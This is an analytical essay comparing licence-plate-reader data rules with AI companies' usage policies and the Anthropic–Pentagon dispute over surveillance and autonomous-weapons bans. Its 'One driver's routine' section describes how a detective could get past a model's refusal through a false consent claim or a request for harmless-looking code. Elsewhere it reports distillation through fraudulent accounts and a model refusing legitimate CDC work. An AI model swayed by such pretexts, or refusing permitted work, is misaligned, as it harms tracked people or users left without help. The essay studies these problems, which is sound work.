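Wyoming's proposal has a partial precedent in New Hampshire, which requires police to purge a read within three minutes unless it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or matched an alert for a missing or wanted person. The law allows alerts but forbids an archive. We can learn little from it about what detectives lose, because measuring that would require comparing similar crimes in places with and without stored reads. Virginia and Washington let police keep reads for 21 days, which preserves most of their value for investigations but leaves three weeks of movements open to misuse.

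A one-week retention limit would probably not have protected the woman in San Jose, because the officer needed only a recent location. It also would not stop someone who searches every few days and saves the results. A three-minute limit would have made both kinds of tracking much harder, but an officer who could add a plate to a hot list would still get an alert whenever the car passed a camera.

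Short retention also makes it more important for the log to record how many reads each search returned, because an auditor can almost never repeat the search.

Alerts are also the main way a three-minute rule could leave an immigration ban unenforced. If the hot list includes administrative immigration warrants, police learn where a driver is the moment a camera reads his plate. A state that wants to prevent this has to restrict the hot list as well as how long plate reads are kept.

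## Applying the same tests to frontier-model usage policies

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems available, sell the ability to analyze data that their customers already hold, so they cannot protect that data by deleting it, as a town can with its plate reads. To prevent misuse, they depend on their usage policies and on what they can see of each request. The failures in plate-reader networks suggest checking who has agreed to the rules, who controls access, whether anyone tests a stated purpose, what the logs contain, who reads them and what happens to a violator.

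### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, forbids using the company's Claude models to target or track people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements or associations. The ban covers live tracking and "analysis of previously collected data", which fairly describes a detective's use of stored plate reads. Its examples of prohibited uses include predictive policing and "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". Users also may not have Claude suggest whom to investigate or arrest, or use it to improve surveillance tools.

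This is stricter than most plate-reader laws. Virginia lets police search stored reads when they reasonably suspect a crime, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no exception for reasonable suspicion, or even for a warrant. It exempts consensual tracking, aggregated or anonymized analysis, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, unless they serve a forbidden purpose. A traffic engineer can ask Claude how many cars cross a bridge each hour, and a detective can ask what the law on searches requires, but neither may ask where a particular driver goes on Sundays.

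Anthropic may negotiate different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The public policy doesn't list those customers or their terms, so an outsider who learns that a federal agency uses Claude to track people can't tell whether the agency is breaking the rules. Negotiations can also fail, as they did with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, prohibit using its services for law enforcement without the company's review and approval. The October 2025 version required approval only for national security and intelligence work. Each approval covers one partner and one use under stated conditions, so it resembles direct sharing between plate-reader networks. Approved agencies must still keep human judgment over high-stakes decisions and follow the company's principles on mass domestic surveillance.

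A private investigator doesn't need this approval, since he isn't the police, but OpenAI's general ban on collecting, monitoring or profiling people's "private or sensitive information" without their authorization does apply to him. He could argue that a car on a public street is neither private nor sensitive, and the judge who dismissed the San Jose suit would agree with part of that. But OpenAI interprets its own rule when it decides whether to close an account, and he can appeal only to the company.

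### Whom the terms bind

Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that, unlike the 2025 version, it spells out who this includes: people who use Anthropic's apps, developers and businesses, customers who get Claude through cloud companies and resellers, and users of other firms' products that contain Claude. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, still advises German product teams not to dismiss them, because a client or legal department can now hold a team to the express wording.

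Naming end users in a contract does not by itself make them parties to it. Suppose a software company builds Claude into a records program for police. The company has agreed to Anthropic's terms, but an officer who uses the program may never have seen them. Anthropic's legal claim would then be against the software company, much as Flock's contracts are with each police department, not between departments. In practice, though, Anthropic can threaten to cut off the whole program, which gives the software company a strong reason to control the officer.

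Firms that pass users through to a model are a greater risk, because they can hide who is asking. OpenAI requires such intermediaries to get its approval, but exempts applications that use a model only to power their own features. Anthropic bans unauthorized resale.

Neither company's terms apply to a person who only receives an output. If the officer emails Claude's answer to an immigration agent, the agent has not submitted a prompt or agreed to any terms, so he is in the same position as the agent the Texas deputy phoned.

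### Why the terms may be hard to enforce in court

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that policymakers put too much trust in AI companies' terms of use, partly because a user who breaks them has probably infringed no copyright. A photographer can license a picture to newspapers only, because anyone who copies it without permission infringes the copyright. But US copyright law requires a human author, so an AI company probably has no copyright in text that its model generates, and most companies claim none. They may also have no copyright in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, if courts regard these as purely functional.

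The company can still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who agreed to the contract. The claim may also be preempted, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a license that limited a CD of phone listings to noncommercial use, although the listings could not be copyrighted. In ML Genius v. Google (2022), a different appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions.

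Henderson and Lemley expect terms against competition, such as bans on using outputs to train a rival model, to do worse in court than terms against harmful use. That seems right, since a ban on training restricts the copying of information, which is the subject of copyright law, while a ban on tracking someone restricts what the user does to that person. The rules on surveillance therefore probably have a firmer legal basis than the rules on training. But if a detective uses Claude to work out a driver's routine, the driver is harmed, and Anthropic would struggle to show that it lost any money. A city has the same problem when someone breaches its sharing agreement.

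Laws against computer intrusion do little to stop misuse by someone with a valid account. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A paying customer who asks a model for something the usage policy forbids could raise the same defense.

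Someone who comes back after a ban is in a weaker legal position. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) discusses cases in which courts barred Power Ventures from entering password-protected websites when the operators had expressly forbidden it, even though users had agreed to let it use their logins. The paper is about reverse engineering software, but its distinction also applies here. The law gives a company more control over access to its own servers than over anything a customer has already taken away.

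When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order over these terms. They suggest the companies had good reason to hold back. The lack of lawsuits is fairly weak evidence about the law, because companies have other reasons not to sue. Many violators are anonymous, abroad or without money, and closing an account takes almost no effort.

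Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, because enforceable terms of use could chill honest research and let companies block competitors. Washington's plate-reader law shows the advantage of legislation, since it covers people who signed no contract and lets drivers harmed by violations sue. But statutes need enforcement too, as California's plate-reader law shows.

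### Replies to the argument and disputes since

Newman and Sawicki (2026), who studied the terms of 86 AI tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, are less skeptical that such terms are binding. They write that US courts treat online terms as contracts, and they cite a 2006 article in which Lemley himself reported that every court to consider the matter had enforced terms that users accept by clicking "I agree". This answers the doubt about whether customers have agreed to anything, but not the doubts about preemption or about people who never clicked.

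Courts may also take a long time to settle the question because about half the tools in the survey (51 percent) require arbitration, which is private and creates no precedent. Many of those clauses exempt intellectual property disputes, so a dispute over training on outputs could end up in open court, while one over surveillance might never become public. The large majority of providers can also change their terms at any time, so a company could quickly tighten its surveillance rules or drop them.

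European law offers some support for contract claims. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) cites Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), in which the court held that a database owner could enforce a contractual ban on scraping even if the database had no copyright protection. The decision doesn't bind American judges, who must apply their own rule on preemption.

The most obvious occasion for an American suit arose in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of breaking its terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and were using the answers to improve their own models, a practice called distillation. The usual obstacles to a suit were smaller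 because the accused were identifiable companies and the harm to Anthropic was commercial.

*License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment fund Variant, separates getting a model's outputs from training on them, because each raises different legal questions. The fraudulent accounts look like the easier target for a lawsuit, since Anthropic controls its accounts and lying to open one is wrong regardless of who owns the outputs. Variant also argues that distillation is a useful check on a few dominant labs, which is a reason not to enforce the training ban even if courts would allow it.

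Anthropic seems to have relied mostly on its own enforcement powers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) includes distillation among seven kinds of misuse. In every case it describes, the company disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other firms. The report does not list lawsuits among these responses.

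A suit over data going into an AI system may test the legal question more closely. Fastcase, which runs a legal research database, sued the legal-services company Alexi in November 2025 over limits in a data license. *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), from the law firm Proskauer, explains that the case could show how courts apply broad terms such as "internal research purposes only" to generative AI. Even a complete win for Fastcase would leave much of Henderson and Lemley's argument intact, because Alexi had a license, and restrictions are hardest to enforce against people who have none.

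OpenAI has widened its training ban. Since November, customers may not use its outputs to prepare data, scores or feedback for a competing model, even if someone else does the training. The ban also covers outputs produced for another reason and later supplied for training. Like Virginia's attempt to keep its rules in force when plate reads pass to another agency, this downstream-use restriction works only while the outputs stay with people who have agreed to it.

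### What a provider can see

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can see far more than a camera owner sees in Flock's logs. It can see the whole request, any file the user pasted in, the answer, and the account's other requests. It can also compare accounts, and so notice when thousands of them are working for the same few labs.

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, describes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, highlights an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. Anthropic then rewrote its usage policy partly in response to these patterns, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

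The report is good evidence that Anthropic can find some elaborate operations, but it doesn't show what share of them the company finds. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, and nobody outside the company can count the ones it missed. The ACLU made the same objection when Flock pointed to arrests of police officers. Anthropic (2026) also reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure combines violations of several policies, including the one on which countries may use Claude, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for tracking people.

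The company can't see what people do with an answer. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a fraudulent email that looks identical to an innocent one. Likewise, a summary of a driver's movements over a week would read the same whether the user wanted to arrest a burglar or wait outside a former wife's office.

How much it can see also depends on how the user reaches the model.

| Route to the model | Who can see the request | Who can stop the user |
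|---|---|---|
| The AI company's own app | The AI company | The AI company |
| Business account | The AI company and perhaps the employer | Either of them |
| Business account without data retention | Automated filters, while the model is answering | The AI company, if a filter catches the request |
| Cloud platform or reseller | The platform; the AI company may see little | The platform; the AI company through its contract |
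| Another firm's app | That firm; the AI company may see only the firm's account | That firm; the AI company by cutting off the whole app |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Only the user | Nobody at a distance |

Some business customers negotiate agreements under which the AI company does not store their requests or the answers. This protects people whose personal details appear in the requests, just as a short retention period protects drivers. In both cases, auditors can't go back a month later and look for a pattern. The company can still screen each request as it arrives and refuse it, but it loses most of its ability to investigate.

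Apps create the same problem that San Francisco had with its regional intelligence center. Unless the developer passes along a separate code for each user, an AI company that sees forbidden requests from a popular app may not know which users sent them, and can only cut off all of the app's users or none.

Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), only 106 of the top 500 models (21.2 percent) explicitly refer to an acceptable-use policy in the document that describes the model. Courts are skeptical of terms that appear only behind a link, so many of these policies may not bind anyone. Developers also lack practical ways to monitor what people do with a model or to stop them. They cannot recall a model once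 someone has downloaded it, just as an Illinois village cannot recall a plate read it has shared with a Texas sheriff.

### Who reads the logs

San Francisco's police caught the intelligence center because they had their own log of its searches. No outside party checks an AI company's records in this way. The company writes the policy, stores the requests, looks for violations and decides what to do about them. If someone uses its model to analyze a driver's movements, neither the driver nor the town that collected the plate reads will receive a log entry.

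Part of the record may still be available if the user works for the police. A department with a business account can often review its employees' requests, much as it can review its own organization log. Those requests may also be public records that a resident could ask for. An officer who uses a personal account on his own phone avoids the department's review, and few residents would be persistent enough to find out.

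Anthropic's new policy makes it easier for the company to act on what it finds. Rijo reports that the 2025 policy let the company restrict users if it "learned" of a violation, while the new one requires only that it "suspect" one. The new policy also adds warnings and limits as possible penalties. Berkeley's police decided that a suspicious term in a log did not prove a violation, but an AI company can throttle an account without such proof.

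Acting on suspicion will also affect innocent people. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who paste tables of times and places into a model is tracking somebody, and that a filter catches 90 percent of trackers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 such users, it would flag 9 trackers and about 100 others, such as delivery managers and bird-watchers. Those odds make a warning reasonable, but not an immediate ban. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare kind of misuse.

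### Checking a purpose before giving access

Most people who open an account with an AI company never have to say what they want it for. OpenAI used to require developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval, according to the change log at the end of its usage policies. The company dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement two weeks later, and said it would monitor for violations instead. Under its 2026 policy, it again asks about intended use in advance, but only for sensitive fields such as law enforcement and for firms that resell access.

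Anthropic runs two programs for people whose legitimate work its filters tend to block. Security researchers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program and biologists to the Life Sciences Verification Program, and the company adjusts its safeguards for those who meet the criteria. These programs are the nearest match to Flock's reason field. In one respect they are better, because somebody can examine the applicant's claim before giving access, whereas anyone with a login can select "stolen vehicle" from Flock's menu.

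Their weakness is that the check happens once, while an officer has to enter a reason for every search. A security researcher who qualifies in March can attack a stranger's network in June, just as a sheriff's office could sign the Illinois declaration and then break it. The company can partly make up for this by comparing later requests with the purpose it approved, much as a supervisor might open the case file behind a case number. Software could do this for every request.

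Anthropic's policy lists no such program for tracking people. A detective with a lawful reason to track someone needs his agency to have a government contract with special terms.

Identity checks establish who a user is. Since July 2026 Anthropic may ask some users for a passport or driver's license and a selfie. A spokesperson said this applies to a small group whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, so that they can appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that the change covers only consumer plans. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, which matters a good deal if labs can open fraudulent accounts by the thousand. They don't reveal why someone is making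 a request, and the Reynoldsburg officer who tracked his former partner was using his real name.

### One driver's routine

Suppose a detective exports 30 days of plate reads for one car, about 150 sightings with times and camera locations. He pastes them into an AI model and asks when the driver usually leaves home and where he is likely to be on Thursday evening.

The town's own controls come first. Its software can require a case number for the search and log the export. A seven-day retention period would leave the detective with only about 35 sightings, which might not show a Thursday pattern. After the export, Flock's system can't affect what he does with the file.

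His department can next block public chatbots on its computers or permit only a business account that it monitors. Under OpenAI's policy, the department would need approval before using the model for police work, and the approval might cover summarizing reports but not tracking drivers. If he opens a personal account on his phone, these controls depend on him telling the company that he is a detective.

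Pasting in the data also creates a legal problem, because it sends plate reads to a private company. California's ban on sharing them outside public agencies seems to cover this. The law exempts data hosting, and the detective might claim that a chatbot qualifies, but a court could well disagree.

The model is the next safeguard. It receives the plate, times, places and question together, so it can recognize an attempt to follow a person's movements. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should refuse unless the agency has special terms. The detective might then say that the car belongs to his own delivery company and that the driver has agreed to the tracking, which the policy permits. This is equivalent to choosing "stolen vehicle" from Flock's menu, except that the model can compare the claim with the location data. A car that spends every night on the same residential street and every Sunday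 morning near a church is probably not a delivery van.

He can avoid that comparison by never showing the model any data. If he asks for a short program that finds the most common place in a table for each hour of the week, the request looks like ordinary office work. He can then run the program on his own computer, and the AI company will have helped him without receiving any plate reads. The company's ban on improving surveillance tools covers this, but the company has almost no chance of noticing.

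If the model does answer his original question, the company may still find out, since a filter or a reviewer could flag the conversation. The company could then warn him or close the account, but he would already have the routine. When he forwards it to an immigration agent, the AI company does not see this, and neither its terms nor the town's agreement with Flock binds the agent.

The detective could also have worked out the pattern by hand in an hour or so. A model would help him much more if he wanted the routines of 500 drivers, which would mean reading 75,000 sightings, but a request of that size is far easier for the company to notice.

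### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that an AI company can refuse requests. A plate-reader network returns whatever a permitted query asks for, because the software checks the login and the declared offense but not whether the search makes sense. A model can consider the content of each request, ask a follow-up question, or help with one part and decline another. This can prevent harm that an audit could only discover afterward. The drawback is that models are less consistent. Flock's word filter was easy to evade but gave the same result every time, while a user who fails to persuade a model can reword the request and try again.

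Anthropic can close any user's account on its own service without asking the user's employer, a power towns lacked over outside users. It also runs the system its rules govern, so it can't be harmed by a sharing setting it doesn't understand.

A refusal by one AI company limits a detective much less than a refusal by a town. The town may hold the only record that a car was on a certain street on a certain evening, and if it denies the search or deletes the read, the detective can't get the information from that camera. If Claude refuses to analyze a file, the detective still has it and can take it to a competitor, an open-weight model or a spreadsheet. Usage policies are therefore most useful for tasks that few other tools can do, and simple analysis of someone's movements isn't one of them.

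The evidence differs too. Much of what is known about plate readers comes from logs that police had to release under public-records laws, and from outsiders who read them against the agencies' wishes. Private companies have no such duty to publish their users' requests, and doing so would raise serious privacy objections. San Francisco's police could report what share of a year's searches were improper, and critics could check how they had counted. Anthropic has banned 1.45 million accounts but has published no total to compare that with, so outsiders cannot calculate even a doubtful rate.

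## When a government rejects the restriction

A detective whom Claude refuses can use a competitor's model instead. The US Defense Department, a far more powerful customer, demanded in early 2026 that Anthropic drop two of its rules, and when Anthropic refused, the department barred the company from its systems. Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute, and their opinions describe in unusual detail what effect a vendor's restriction has once a government is using the model.

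### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to a federal trial court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Since March 2025 the military has had its own version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The military's terms were looser than ordinary customers' terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software picks a target and launches the strike.

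For a long time the department did not treat these bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

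Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The reliability argument is partly an engineering judgment that a better model could change, but the surveillance argument is mostly a judgment about the law, which a government is much less likely to accept from a supplier.

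### From a deadline to a designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the trial court's order, pointed out that these threats conflict, because the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation as a danger to it.

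Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal notices, which reached the company on March 4, were narrower. They relied on two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, that let the department exclude a supplier from certain information technology. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until March 19.

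Under Secretary Emil Michael gave most of the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum he wrote on March 2. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that the company had become hostile in the press, questioned the use of Claude in a current operation, and demanded a role in approving operational decisions.

The last charge goes back to a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may well have meant this as a concession, and Lin found no evidence that the company sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. But officers would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during a battle.

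The questioned operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, says that press reports in the record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the department, before it acted, that the company did not object to that use.

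### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to decline some tasks, running filters that can intervene during use, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Both disputed bans were in the military's usage policy. Lin described this as a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technologically. The company also couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores.

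| Kind of limit | What happens when a user asks for a forbidden task | Who can change it | In Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The model may do it, and the user has broken a promise | Both sides, by agreement | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Filter | The software can detect the request and may block it | Whoever controls the filter | Scores prompts but cannot block them |
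| Training | The model declines, if the training worked | Anthropic, by training another version | Anthropic tailors the model to national security work |

A contractual limit resembles the Illinois declaration because the vendor has to trust the customer's promise. A limit built into the model is more like a sharing setting that is switched off. It doesn't depend on a promise, but it can also stop a user who has done nothing wrong.

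The second kind of limit mattered most to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The case title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Lin's order doesn't give the subject of those prompts, but a disease researcher's questions can resemble those of someone trying to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help with that. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the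 limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

These refusals are good evidence that a vendor's limits can block legitimate government work even when the vendor doesn't want them to, but they are weak evidence about the two disputed bans, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those on the military. Deleting the bans would not by itself have changed what Claude was trained to refuse, so a department that feared refusals in the field needed a differently trained model and thorough testing.

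### How the two courts ruled

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government should have given it a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions had described adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

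The evidence on sabotage was one-sided in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic showed that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's actions were also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

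On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function, so the majority did not need to find an adversary or a bad motive. In the majority's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

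The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic has no hidden switch. It noted that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. This is a fair concern for any long-term customer, but it applies equally to every company that sells AI models, and the department's testing of each new version should reveal at least the more obvious refusals.

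| | Trial court, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None over a deployed model | It shapes each new version |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

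The courts disagree less about the law than the results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, but the courts do disagree about why the department acted. The majority relied on the sequence of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei published a long article on AI weapons in January, but the department kept negotiating until the company rejected the term.

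That is strong evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion. But Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's hostility in the press among the things that had raised the risk, so that hostility probably made the response harsher, even if it did not cause it.

The majority's reasoning on the two issues is hard to reconcile. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. It found a risk under the statute partly because Anthropic can control how Claude behaves. But if Amodei had signed on February 27, the company would have had just as much control over the next version. The department could reasonably reply that the refusal showed how Anthropic might use that control, but then a company's status as a security risk depends largely on its views about how the military should use AI.

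Henderson argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words like "sabotage", so it should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, and an open restriction in a contract is neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The statute requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The majority applied this test loosely, accepting that he could make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

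Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He writes that the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

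The section 4713 exclusion meanwhile remains in force. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reporters expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

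### Whether a vendor should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The language is rhetorical, but there is a serious argument about accountability behind it. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, voters can remove the officials who run it, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could rule out lawful uses, a commander would have to plan around the policies of dozens of companies, and any of those policies might change.

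Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when it depends on a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The government also says it can't inspect what it is buying. At a July hearing, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*, an Associated Press report. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a related worry about undisclosed guardrails in the product. This concern is much stronger for limits in the model than for limits in a contract, because an officer can read a contract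 before a mission but might discover a trained refusal only during it.

Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and another Lawfare article argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using one.

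The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from its contractors' products, which might then fail in the same way. A term in those contracts could address that problem, but it would also be a form of exclusion. The need to keep Claude out of military systems still doesn't justify Hegseth's broader announcement, which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its payroll office.

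The remaining question is whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) told the appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect Americans when agencies apply AI to the huge datasets they hold. Plate readers illustrate the problem because almost no federal rules restrict what an agency does with a plate read once it has one. Under "any lawful use", an analyst could ask a model for the weekly routines of thousands of drivers unless some law forbade it.

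A usage policy is an unreliable way to fill that gap. Congress could pass a rule that applies to every vendor and lasts longer than a contract. Until it does, removing the restrictions a private company wrote would leave many kinds of analysis with very little restriction.

### What other vendors accepted

Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published and Lin's order quotes, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He wrote this about a rival on the day his own company lost the government's business, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

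If OpenAI runs the model, it can check whether the department follows the company's principles on mass domestic surveillance, as it would with any other customer. If the department or a contractor runs it, as with Claude Gov, OpenAI has only a promise, and would learn of a violation from a leak, a contractor or the department itself.

The Venezuelan episode suggests that a vendor can be hurt just by asking how its product was used. Whatever Anthropic's executive meant by the question to the contractor, the department cited it as a reason to consider the company a risk. Other vendors will have noticed, and a vendor that is afraid to ask about a use can't enforce a rule against it.

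A better check would come from someone with a security clearance who does not answer to the people using the model. The Justice Department's inspector general does roughly this for the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. The Defense Department's inspector general could read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, check a sample of high-scoring prompts against the contract and publish the number of violations. That would check compliance with a limit on surveillance without letting a vendor see military secrets or interrupt an operation.

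The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, took up the same question in a draft contract clause. The March 2026 text would have let agencies use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding vendor policies such as Anthropic's bans in every contract that included the clause, without any negotiation. The June text dropped that language. Without the override, a vendor can still propose its limits, and an agency that dislikes them can buy from someone else.

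### How this differs from the plate-reader cases

In the plate-reader disputes, a federal agency could get around a state's or town's restriction by having someone else run the search. The Pentagon wanted a continuing supply of new models, which only the vendor can train, so it had no such workaround and asked the vendor to remove the restriction.

The federal government also has more power over a company than over a town. The anti-commandeering doctrine shields towns from federal orders but does not cover Anthropic, so Hegseth could threaten the company with the Defense Production Act. A village that closes its network to outsiders risks losing access to their data, whereas Anthropic told the appeals court that its designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.
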